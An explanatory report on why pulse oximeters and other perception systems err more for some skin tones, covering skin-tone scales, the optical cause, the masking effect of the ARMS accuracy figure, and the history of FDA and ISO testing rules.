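# Why subgroup performance gaps persist after they are discovered in deployed perception systems

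## What is a subgroup performance gap, and when is it closed?

A subgroup performance gap is a difference in a system's error between groups of people, such as those with lighter and darker skin or adults and children. Researchers have measured such gaps in medical sensors, facial recognition, pedestrian detection for cars and software that classifies photographs of skin. Some of the gaps have persisted for many years after they were discovered. The pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, is a simple example.

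If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both have 92% of their arterial haemoglobin carrying oxygen, the same model of oximeter might show 94% for the first and 95% for the second. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models on 903 critically ill adults in England and found that, at the same arterial oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The National Health Service (NHS) had supplied these models to covid patients at home, and its guidance told them to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Under those rules, the first patient would seek medical help and the second would stay at home, although an accurate reading would have sent both to hospital.

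### Error rates, and what an average hides

The oximeter is a perception system, meaning a device or program that takes a physical signal from a person (light through a finger, a photograph of a mole, a video frame of a street) and turns it into a reading, a label or a detection. A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait that ought to make no difference to whether the answer is right. A performance gap is a difference in the system's errors between subgroups. A difference in its answers is not necessarily a gap. Melanoma is more common in people with light skin, so a cancer classifier that flags more light-skinned patients may be working correctly.

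The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of real cases that a system fails to report. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it reports as cases. Suppose a device screens 1,000 people for low oxygen, 900 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and one in ten of each group has low oxygen. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Real cases | Missed | False negative rate | False alarms | False positive rate | Right answers |
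|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (900) | 90 | 9 | 10% | 81 of 810 | 10% | 90% |
| Darker skin (100) | 10 | 4 | 40% | 3 of 90 | 3% | 93% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 100 | 13 | 13% | 84 of 900 | 9% | 90% |

The bottom row makes the device look decent, with 13% of cases missed overall, but it misses 40% of cases among people with darker skin. The last column is misleading because it ranks the groups in the wrong order. The device is right more often on darker skin because it rarely raises a false alarm there and healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one.

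Real oximeters show the same pattern. Martin and colleagues found that they missed more cases of low oxygen and raised fewer false alarms in patients with dark skin, as expected if the devices read slightly high on those patients. In the same data, A<sub>RMS</sub>, the single accuracy figure on which oximeter approval has been based, did not differ consistently by skin tone.

Ten real cases are also very few. If the invented device had caught one more of them, its miss rate on darker skin would have dropped from 40% to 30%. An audit is a test of a system's errors by group, carried out by someone other than its maker. Auditors therefore have to seek out the small group and the rare cases within it. Martin and colleagues deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin, but only 95 of their 5,656 arterial samples had oxygen saturation below 88%, too few for a precise estimate of how often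 the oximeters missed oxygen that low.

### How researchers record skin tone

Comparing error rates by skin tone requires recording each person's skin tone, and no method for this has become a gold standard. Three methods are in common use.

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* that it was designed in 1975 to help doctors choose a first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin. Types V and VI were added later. The original questionnaire took no account of colour, yet researchers now use the types as a colour chart, often by asking someone to judge a photograph. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*,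 Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the types with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument held against the skin to measure its colour. Across 47 patients at a New York cancer centre, the Fitzpatrick types matched measured colour less well overall than two colour charts did, and neither chart matched it closely.

The Monk scale is one of those charts. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, developed its ten shades with Google, and a rater picks the shade closest to the person's skin. The result depends on the rater and the lighting. In Weir and colleagues' clinic, two raters standing beside the patient agreed well, but when one of them later rated white-light photographs of the same skin, the ratings were 0.7 of a shade lighter on average. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, had three annotators rate facial images of 90 hospital patients.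 On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators ranged from 0.64 down to 0.30 on the Monk scale, and agreement was about as poor on the Fitzpatrick scale. The annotators also rated patients closer to the middle of the scale than the patients rated themselves, though the patients had no mirror, so some of that difference may come from errors in their own ratings. One response is to record a spread of shades for each person, as in *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for computer vision models, for which three annotators each chose as many Monk shades as seemed to fit.

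The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the rater with an instrument. A colorimeter or spectrophotometer reports the lightness of the skin, *L*\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its yellowness, *b*\*. The angle follows from the two:

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π

Skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 20 has an ITA of 45°, and skin with a lightness of 35 and a yellowness of 15 has an ITA of −45°. These angles are close to those of the typical light and dark patients whom Martin and colleagues compared (46° and −44°).

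Repeated ITA readings from one instrument agree closely, but readings from different instruments may not. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, and one gave angles about 36° lower than the other on average. Draft US guidance on oximeter testing sets a minimum of 12.5% of participants with an ITA below −50°. Two of the 52 people were below that threshold on one device and nine were on the other, so the choice of device would determine whether the same group met the minimum.

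ITA also has no natural category boundaries, so researchers usually choose where to divide the scale. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann et al., 2023) points out that this brings back some of the subjectivity that the instrument was meant to remove. The original categories came from measurements of people of European ancestry. When Weir and colleagues computed ITA from close-up photographs of skin, the results barely agreed with the colorimeter measurements. Researchers therefore cannot reliably calculate ITA from the old clinical photographs that supply much of the data for dermatology AI.

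In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same 789 people. The share with dark skin was 14% using an ITA below −30°, 16% using the three darkest Monk shades, and 26% using Fitzpatrick types V and VI. A maker could therefore describe the same test group as fairly diverse or not very diverse, depending on the method it chose.

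The choice of skin-tone scale can also affect whether a gap shows up. Weir and colleagues ran an open-source melanoma classifier on 587 images of skin lesions presumed harmless, and its risk scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types. This result is tentative because only 38 of the images were in the two darkest shades present.

Race and ethnicity are a poor stand-in for these measures, but many studies use them because hospital records often list race and seldom skin tone. In their 2025 preprint, Lipnick and colleagues reported ITAs from −76° to 39° among participants who identified as Black or African American, and from −32° to 59° among those who identified as White. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (2024), a study of 579 patients at one hospital, also found wide variation in skin colour within each racial category. Grouping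 by race therefore mixes light and dark skin within each group, which blurs any effect of pigment. Other differences between the groups, such as how ill patients were on arrival, can also affect the comparison. A study by race can show which groups have more errors, but it cannot by itself show that pigment caused them.

### From discovery to repair

Once an audit has established a gap, six things have to happen before anyone can be confident that it has closed. Researchers publish it, and the maker or a regulator acknowledges it. A regulator, or a buyer with enough influence, requires an improvement. The maker fixes the fault in a new model or product, and users replace the old version. Finally, someone tests again on the devices people are using by then.

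The steps can be years apart. According to MedTech Dive (2026), a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the devices' accuracy in 2021. The requirement is still not in place. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the draft guidance with the 12.5% minimum, is marked "Not for implementation" and contains only non-binding recommendations. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency has put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. The international standard for oximeters has moved faster. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite a 2026 edition under which makers are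 expected to test across the world's range of skin tones.

The steps can happen in a different order. Without waiting for a final rule, the device maker Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for a new oximetry processor that it describes as more consistent across skin tones. By the company's account, this is the fourth step, but there is no independent check yet.

A gap can be closed in three senses. It is *closed on a benchmark* when a model passes a fixed test set without showing it, *closed in new products* when a corrected product is on sale, and *closed in use* when the devices people rely on no longer show it. A gap can be closed in new products long before it is closed in use, because a new product does not change the installed base, meaning the devices already bought and still working. An oximeter someone already owns, for example, will keep reading as it did when it left the factory.

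None of the three requires a difference of exactly zero, so someone has to decide how large a difference is tolerable, and that choice can determine whether a gap counts as closed. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compares 34 oximeters under several sets of rules. With test groups of 24 people, 28 of the 34 passed the 2017 international standard, which set no condition on skin tone, and one passed the criteria then expected from the FDA. Even the FDA's draft may be too lenient. Martin and colleagues calculate that it would allow a 1.5-point difference across 100° of ITA. That is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and differences of that size were associated with much higher miss rates on dark skin.

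### Four cases

Pulse oximeters are the first of four systems whose gaps have a long enough record to follow from discovery to the present. Dermatology AI classifies images of skin, mostly to tell cancers from harmless lesions. Pedestrian detection software finds people in a car's camera images so that the car can brake or steer away. Facial analysis software estimates traits such as gender from a photograph of a face, and the closely related facial recognition software matches a face to an identity.

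They are comparable because in each, light from a person's body reaches a sensor, a machine uses that light to produce a result, and researchers have published evidence that the result is wrong more often for some groups than for others. A miss in any of the first three can injure or kill. Facial analysis is included because auditors audited it again after the first results came out, which shows what publication changed.

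The differences among these systems matter just as much. The oximeter is a sensor whose errors have a known physical source. Dermatology AI learns from example images, so its errors depend heavily on whose skin appears in them. Pedestrian detection is also trained on images, but the software in cars on sale is proprietary, and outside researchers generally cannot run it on test images. A facial analysis company that runs its software on its own servers can replace the model for every customer overnight, so closing a gap in a new product is nearly the same as closing it in use.

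Studies also differ in which systems the researchers could obtain. Martin and colleagues got their oximeters through the route by which the NHS supplied patients, so they measured the performance of actual products, although on intensive care patients rather than people at home. Much of the research on dermatology AI and pedestrian detection tests research models, which academics have trained themselves or downloaded. A gap in a research model is evidence that common training data and methods tend to produce gaps. A commercial product may have different training data, a different alarm threshold or, in a car, radar as well as cameras, so its gap may be larger or smaller.

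Performance on a research test set can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 skin image competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to clinical variety. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), which pools results from many studies, found that accuracy was highest in specialist settings and lowest on smartphones. Similarly, narrowing a gap in research may not narrow it in clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* also describes how Daneshjou and colleagues narrowed a skin tone gap in dermatology AI by fine-tuning the models (training them further on chosen examples), but a clinic's software won't change until the company that sells it does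 the same.

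## Why does a pulse oximeter read too high on dark skin, and why did its tests not show it?

Blood is bright red when it carries plenty of oxygen and darker when it carries less. A pulse oximeter uses this colour difference to estimate oxygen saturation through the skin. Saturation is the share of haemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells that transports oxygen) with oxygen bound to it. Doctors write it as SaO<sub>2</sub> when a laboratory has measured it in arterial blood, and as SpO<sub>2</sub> when an oximeter has estimated it.

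### From two colours of light to a percentage

An oximeter clip contains two LEDs, one red (about 660 nanometres) and one infrared (about 900 to 940 nanometres). A detector measures how much of each light passes through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs red light much more strongly than haemoglobin with oxygen. In the infrared, haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more, but the difference is smaller. As oxygen saturation falls, the blood therefore absorbs more red light relative to infrared.

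Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, and the device has to separate their effect from that of the arteries. It does so by the pulse. With each heartbeat the arteries swell with blood and let slightly less light through, while everything else in the finger stays nearly constant. For each colour, the oximeter divides the small pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get a number called the ratio of ratios, *R*. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write it as

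*R* = (Δ*T*<sub>red</sub> / *T*<sub>red</sub>) / (Δ*T*<sub>infrared</sub> / *T*<sub>infrared</sub>)

where *T* is the average light that gets through and Δ*T* is the change over a heartbeat. A calibration formula turns *R* into a percentage. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

SpO<sub>2</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub> × *R*

Makers find the two constants by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff draw blood from an artery in the wrist. At each step, the maker pairs the device's *R* with the SaO<sub>2</sub> that a laboratory analyser measures in the blood, then fits the line through the pairs. According to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, the processor already holds this calibration when the device is sold, so most users never calibrate it.

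A patient's reading is thus the average saturation the volunteers had when the device recorded the same *R*. If the patient's skin alters *R* in a way that the volunteers' skin did not, the reading will be wrong even though the device is working as designed.

### Why melanin does not cancel out

In principle, melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, should not affect the reading. It lies in the outermost layer of the skin, which contains no blood and does not pulse. If 100 units of red light get through a finger with little pigment and each heartbeat removes 2 of them, the pulsing part is 2% of the steady part. If darker skin blocks half the light, 50 units get through and each heartbeat removes 1, which is still 2%. Dividing the pulsing part by the steady part cancels out any constant absorber, provided that it weakens all the light in the beam by the same proportion.

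The LEDs in a pulse oximeter emit a band of wavelengths. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) notes that this band can span more than 80 nanometres. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly than the longer ones, so the red light that emerges from dark skin has a longer average wavelength than the light that went in. At around 660 nanometres, the absorption of oxygen-free haemoglobin drops steeply as the wavelength increases. When blood is short of oxygen, each pulse of blood therefore absorbs a smaller share of the shifted light. This lowers *R*, the ratio the device uses to calculate saturation, and the device shows a higher saturation.

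An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of the LED's red light has a shorter wavelength and half a longer one, and a heartbeat removes 2.6% of the shorter-wavelength light and 1.8% of the longer, an average of 2.2%. If the heartbeat also removes 2.2% of the infrared light, *R* is 1, and the calibration line SpO<sub>2</sub> = 110 − 25*R* gives a reading of 85%. If skin pigment then lets through 40% of the shorter wavelength and 60% of the longer one, the heartbeat removes 0.4 × 2.6% + 0.6 × 1.8% = 2.12% of the remaining red light. *R* falls to 0.96, and the display shows 86% for the same blood.

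The error grows as saturation falls because the steep absorption curve is that of haemoglobin without oxygen, which is scarce in well-oxygenated blood. A similar shift in wavelength hardly matters in the infrared, where the absorption curves are fairly flat.

Which patients get the error depends on the skin color of the calibration volunteers. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of volunteers usually have light skin, so the calibration line fits light skin and reads too high on dark skin. A line fitted mainly to volunteers with dark skin would read too low on light skin and cause more false alarms for those patients. Recruiting a more diverse group would therefore change how the error is distributed but would not remove it.

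A maker could instead add a correction for skin tone to the formula, but this is hard to get right. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* (Chan, Rathod and Franklin, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to adjust readings by ITA, which reduced the error on dark skin but increased it on other skin tones. The paper's own correction sharply reduced the error, but it was tested in simulated skin.

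### How good the evidence for this explanation is

Hospital comparisons by race mix the effect of pigment with other differences between patients. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) isolated pigment by using live Hampshire pigs, which have naturally dark and pale patches. Dark and pale skin on the same animal receive the same blood, so differences in illness or treatment cannot explain a difference between the patches. Across a broad range of saturations, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen through the dark patches, and the output calculated from it was also weaker. We would expect this pattern from a device that reads too high when oxygen is low. The researchers built their own oximeter, which reads light reflected from the skin, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not estimate the error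 in a commercial finger clip.

Pologe and colleagues tested the LED's role by replacing it with a laser, whose red light spans less than one nanometre. They first used artificial fingers with human blood pumped through them. They placed a glass slide in front of the sensor, coated with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter red wavelengths more than longer ones. The polish shifted the LED's average wavelength by about 7 nanometres. It made a commercial LED oximeter read too high, with a larger error at lower oxygen levels, but did not change the laser device's readings.

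Pologe and colleagues then lowered the oxygen of 18 healthy volunteers, nine from the three darkest shades of the Monk scale and nine from the three lightest. Each volunteer wore four laser prototypes and two commercial LED oximeters at once. The variance of the errors was about 5.5 for each LED device and 3.5 for the lasers, equivalent to standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.9 percentage points. They attribute most of the LED devices' extra variance to their different errors on light and dark skin. The study was a small pilot from Zynex Monitoring Solutions, the company developing the laser device. The laser sensors also sat near the base of the nail, a slightly different place on the finger from the LED sensors.

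Benner and colleagues estimated how single-wavelength light would affect patients. They used pooled results from recent hospital studies, in which oximeters read on average 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 too high for White patients, with a scatter of 4.48 and 3.80 points. They defined occult hypoxaemia as a true saturation below 88% with a reading of 92% or more. Assuming normally distributed errors, they calculated that when the display shows 94%, 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients have a true saturation below 88%. Over all readings, the risk of occult hypoxaemia was 5.4% for Black patients and 2.6% for White patients. The ratio of 2.1 is close to the 1.84 observed in the pooled studies, so the simple model describes existing devices reasonably well.

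The next step is much less secure. Benner and colleagues plotted the two groups' errors against typical melanin densities from a separate study, then extended the line to zero melanin to estimate how an oximeter unaffected by pigment would perform. This gave a measurement bias close to zero, a scatter of 3.1 points and a risk of 0.9% for everyone. The risk would fall by 83% for Black patients and 65% for White patients. But a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two points cannot be used to test whether the relationship is linear. The calculation also assumes that melanin accounts for the entire difference between the two groups, though illness and circulation may account for part of it.

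Some evidence also suggests that the LED's band of wavelengths is not the only cause. Chan and colleagues simulated light travelling through a six-layer model of skin at 43 concentrations of melanin and 11 levels of saturation. *R* fell as melanin rose, and a calibration curve fitted to the lightest skin gave readings that were too high on darker skin. A band of wavelengths cannot have produced this effect, because the simulation used one exact red wavelength and one exact infrared wavelength. The formula for *R* assumes that red and infrared light travel equally far through the tissue and lose the same share to scattering in every person. Chan and colleagues point to such assumptions as a likely source of error, since melanin absorbs and scatters the two colours differently. If they are right, a laser oximeter would reduce the gap but not eliminate it. But their simulated sensor sat on the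 surface and collected mostly light that had travelled through shallow skin, and a clip that shines light through the whole finger may behave differently.

Not every LED oximeter shows the gap. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 models in the laboratory, and only 11 read higher on people with dark skin than on people with light skin. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 data points, and found only one statistically significant difference between dark and light skin, 0.28 points at saturations of 70% to 80%. Differences in the LEDs, the calibration volunteers or the software could explain why some models do better. In a *JAMA* commentary, Michael Lipnick of the Hypoxia Research Laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues wrote that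 there is still no consensus on why pigment appears to affect only some oximeters. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces the commentary.

If some oximeter models can read nearly the same on all skin tones, a good test could have separated them from the others.

### What A<sub>RMS</sub> adds up, and what it hides

A maker tests a finished oximeter much as it calibrated it, by lowering volunteers' oxygen saturation in steps from about 100% to 70%. Each blood sample gives one error, the displayed SpO<sub>2</sub> minus the SaO<sub>2</sub> measured in the blood. The FDA warns in its 2025 draft guidance that bench simulators may not reproduce all the physiological and optical factors and are not suitable for judging the accuracy of SpO<sub>2</sub>.

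The accuracy root mean square, or A<sub>RMS</sub>, condenses all these errors into one figure. The tester squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result combines measurement bias, the average error, with scatter, the standard deviation of the errors around that average:

A<sub>RMS</sub>² = (measurement bias)² + (scatter)²

A device with a scatter of 2.5 points and no measurement bias has an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 2.5. If the same device read 1.5 points too high on average, its A<sub>RMS</sub> would be √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 2.9, which is still under a limit of 3. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and the patient should seek help if the display shows 94% or less. If errors follow a normal distribution, the device without measurement bias shows more than 94%, and so misses the case, 11.5% of the time. The device that reads 1.5 points high misses it 27.4% of the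 time.

| Measurement bias | Scatter | A<sub>RMS</sub> | Chance of missing a true 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| 1.5 too high | 2.5 | 2.9 | 27.4% |
| 1.5 too low | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6% |
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 15.0% |

The last three rows have the same A<sub>RMS</sub>, but their miss rates range from 3.6% to 27.4%. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a device that reads too high has the same A<sub>RMS</sub> as one that reads too low by the same amount. The device that reads low misses few cases but raises many false alarms, while the one that reads high does the reverse. For a patient whose true saturation is a healthy 96%, reading 1.5 points high cuts the chance of a false alarm from 21% to 8%.

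Missed cases increase sharply because the alert level is only 3 points from the true value. When a patient's saturation is near a threshold, a shift of 1.5 points moves a sizeable share of the readings across it. A<sub>RMS</sub> contains no threshold, so it does not measure this effect, which is why it did not reveal the gap in Martin and colleagues' data. They warn that it would be equally insensitive to other errors of that size.

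Having few dark-skinned people in the test group hides the gap further. In a hypothetical test of eight people with light skin and two with dark skin, the scatter is 2.5 points in everyone, and the device has no measurement bias on light skin but reads 1.5 points high on dark skin. The A<sub>RMS</sub> of the whole group is 2.6, barely above the 2.5 that a device without a gap would score. Even if the device read 3 points high on dark skin, A<sub>RMS</sub> would only reach 2.8 and the device would pass, yet it would miss half of all dark-skinned patients whose true saturation was 91%.

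Buyers also learn little from laboratory scores about errors at the bedside. Applying the formula above to the pooled hospital figures that Benner and colleagues used gives an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 3.8 for White patients and 4.6 for Black patients, both over 3. Part of the excess may come from the hospital studies themselves, because staff do not always take the blood sample at the moment of the reading. But laboratory volunteers are also healthy, lie still and have good circulation, unlike many patients.

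### Who was in the test group

Until recently, the rules for testing pulse oximeters required very few people with dark skin, if any. The 2017 edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard requires observations from only ten people. Martin and colleagues found no requirement on skin tone in it, although Pologe and colleagues read it as requiring two darkly pigmented people among the ten. According to the *JAMA* commentary, the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten healthy adults, including at least two with "darkly pigmented" skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

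The guidance did not define "darkly pigmented", so testers had to judge for themselves. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports tests of 11 popular models on 34 healthy people, whose skin tone was recorded both by eye, on a version of the Fitzpatrick scale, and with a spectrophotometer. The scale often classed people's skin as dark when the spectrophotometer did not. A test group could therefore include its two "darkly pigmented" people but nobody with very dark skin. Nine of the 11 models performed worse on the darkest category than on the lightest, and five had an A<sub>RMS</sub> above the FDA's limit of 3.

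With only ten people in a test, even the overall result depends heavily on who they are. In the comparison of 34 oximeters, the researchers simulated drawing different test groups from their volunteers, and 18 of the models could pass or fail depending on who was drawn. A maker could therefore improve its chance of passing by running several small tests and submitting the best one. The 2025 FDA draft addresses this by asking makers to count everyone who enrols, including people whose data are incomplete.

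### The new rules

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 and the 2026 edition of the ISO standard both require larger and more diverse test groups and address the gap between skin tones separately from A<sub>RMS</sub>. The ISO standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), calls this gap differential bias and defines it as the overall dependence of each participant's average error on a factor such as pigmentation.

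| | ISO 2017 | FDA 2013 | FDA draft, 2025 | ISO 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 or more | 150 or more | More than in 2017 (24 in the 2025 draft) |
| Skin tone | No requirement | At least 2, or 15% if more, "darkly pigmented" | At least 25% in each of three Monk groups | Equal contributions across the range (at least 6 dark and 6 light in the 2025 draft) |
| A<sub>RMS</sub> limit | 4 | 3 | Below 3, with statistical significance | Lower than in 2017 |
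| Gap between skin tones | No limit | No limit | Below 3.5 points at SaO<sub>2</sub> of 70–85%, below 1.5 points above 85% | Makers must determine it |

In the FDA draft, testers sort volunteers by forehead skin tone into Monk shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. At least half of the darkest group must also have a forehead ITA of −50° or below. Testers also measure ITA on the finger, where the sensor's light enters. The maker must collect at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood sample, and the device must pass three criteria. The A<sub>RMS</sub> across all volunteers must be below 3. The largest difference in measurement bias between any two Monk groups must be within the limits in the table. The same limits apply to the difference in bias that a statistical model predicts for a 100° change in finger ITA, roughly the distance from very light to very dark skin.

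For each criterion, the maker has to show statistically that the true value is below the limit, so a measured value just under it is not enough. The number of participants therefore matters. Suppose that people's average errors vary within each skin tone group with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. In a test of 24 people, with six in each group being compared, the measured difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The maker could not show that the gap was below 1.5 points even if the device had no gap. With 38 people in each group, about a quarter of 150, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, and the device would pass if the measured difference was less than about 0.8 points.

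That probably explains much of why only one of the 34 oximeters met the criteria the FDA was then expected to adopt when tested in groups of 24, although most did not read higher on dark skin. More passed in larger groups. By contrast, 21 of the 34 met the criteria ISO was then expected to adopt, one fewer than the 22 that met the FDA's 2013 limit on A<sub>RMS</sub>.

### Arguments over the FDA's draft

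Device makers objected most to the 150 participants. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, an industry group, called the number arbitrary and said it was based on data from one "borderline performing device". The association and AdvaMed, another industry group, warned that commercial laboratories could not test the whole US market on that scale and that shortages might follow. Both groups and the oximeter maker Medtronic wanted the FDA to adopt the ISO standard, which calls for 24 participants.

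These groups represent companies that would pay for the tests, but Lipnick and colleagues, who support stricter rules, share part of the concern. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could run such studies soon. Large companies might then test only their new models and drop older ones, which would force hospitals to buy expensive replacements. They propose letting the number of participants vary with the device, because a precise oximeter with a small gap can be validated with fewer people than a mediocre one. The draft mentions such adaptive studies, in which the maker adjusts the sample size as data come in, but Lipnick and colleagues want it to set a minimum.

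The arithmetic above supports the FDA on the main point, because a group of 24 can show that a device has a large gap but is too small to show that it has none. However, the expense of proving that a device is good could keep good devices off the market, and a regulator has to weigh that against the harm from devices with a hidden gap.

Other critics, including Martin and colleagues, think the limits are too loose. The draft would allow a 1.5-point difference, which raises missed cases from 11.5% to 27.4% in the example above. At lower saturations it allows up to 3.5 points. If a patient's true saturation is 85% and the scatter is 2.5 points, a device that reads 3.5 points high shows more than 92% about 8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a device without measurement bias. The draft's requirement for statistical proof partly answers this criticism, because a device's measured difference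 would have to be well below the limit to pass. But a very precise device, or one tested in a very large study, could still pass with a difference close to the limit. Lipnick and colleagues add that the limits are based largely on assumptions and on preliminary data from only one or two oximeters.

They also criticise the draft's definition of a diverse group, which requires only 12.5% of participants to have skin that an instrument measures as dark. The draft sets no ITA boundaries for light and medium skin, so testers still assign people to those groups by eye. Lipnick and colleagues would set boundaries for all three groups, as ISO had proposed to do. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association objected that the FDA's Monk groups differ from ISO's and would burden manufacturers with sorting the same volunteers in two ways.

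Both sets of rules still rely on healthy adults in a laboratory, and makers can run the tests themselves. Lipnick and colleagues report that testers commonly warm the volunteers' hands, which makes the devices look better. Warmth brings more blood to the fingers and strengthens the pulsing signal, and some data suggest that it can hide differences in performance between skin tones. The draft asks makers to report how strong the pulse signal was but does not forbid warming. In *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*, McCarty (2025) reports that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish the oximeter standard together, told the FDA that pigmentation is not the only thing that matters. An FDA advisory panel had said in 2022 that weak blood flow, among other factors, explained some of the difference in performance.

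Testing on patients would be the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. Lipnick and colleagues note that few patients in well-equipped hospitals stay at a steady low saturation for long, because staff treat them. The FDA similarly argues for laboratory studies because they can cover the whole range from 70% to 100%, whereas data from patients probably cover less of it. As a compromise, Lipnick and colleagues suggest that laboratories keep using healthy volunteers but imitate hospital conditions more closely.

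## Why did the pulse oximeter gap go uncorrected for decades?

Doctors began reporting in the 1980s, soon after hospitals started using pulse oximeters, that the devices' accuracy differed between skin tones. Researchers later measured the difference in volunteers and patients, and the FDA advised makers to test their devices on a few people with dark skin. Companies still sold models that read too high on people with dark skin, and the FDA did not propose a limit on the difference until 2025.

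### The first reports

*Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on biased medical devices in the pandemic, dates the first evidence of inaccurate fingertip readings to the 1970s. It cites a 1987 study by Cecil and colleagues in which pulse oximeters were less accurate for patients with darker skin.

In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin published the first report asking manufacturers to address the gap. They wanted to know which oximeter reading staff could safely aim for when setting the oxygen supply of ventilated patients. According to *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation*, they adjusted the oxygen for 54 ventilated patients, 29 Black and 25 white, and recorded both the oximeter reading and the pressure of oxygen in the arterial blood. They used a pressure of 60 mmHg, which corresponds to a saturation of roughly 90%, as the safety threshold.

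Tobin and Jubran (2022) recalled in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* that when staff aimed for a reading of 92%, oxygen pressure was safe in 91.7% of the white patients but only 50% of the Black patients. Errors of more than 4 points occurred in 27% of the Black patients' readings and 11% of the white patients'.

A higher target of 95% gave Black patients enough oxygen, but *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* notes that it also made it harder to avoid giving too much. Some patients reached an oxygen pressure of 198 mmHg, more than three times the threshold, and prolonged exposure to high concentrations of oxygen can injure the lungs.

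Jubran and Tobin attributed the error to calibration data that came largely from white volunteers. They recommended that makers collect data from Black patients and improve their formulas. Thirty-one years later, they wrote that they knew of no maker that had tried. But some makers may have improved their devices without announcing it. The formulas are trade secrets, so outsiders can't check them, and only 11 of the 34 models in the laboratory comparison read higher on dark skin.

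Like other hospital comparisons by race, the 1990 study could not separate the effect of skin colour from that of illness. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) avoided this problem by testing healthy volunteers, 11 with dark skin and 10 with light skin. They lowered the volunteers' oxygen, held it steady for two or three minutes at each level, and compared readings from three oximeters with arterial blood measurements. At a true saturation of 60–70%, the devices read on average 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin. The difference between the groups was 2.35 points for the Nonin model, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. The Nellcor's difference was statistically significant at every saturation level, and the Nonin's only below 70%.

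The same researchers then tested 36 people on three oximeters, each with a clip sensor and a disposable adhesive one. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) reported that readings depended heavily on the sensor. At saturations of 70–80%, the Masimo device read 2.61 points too high with the clip and 1.58 points too low with the adhesive sensor. Dark skin also raised readings, more so with adhesive sensors, and two instruments could differ by as much as 10 points in dark-skinned volunteers. The researchers called the errors "clinically important" below 80% and asked for studies of patients.

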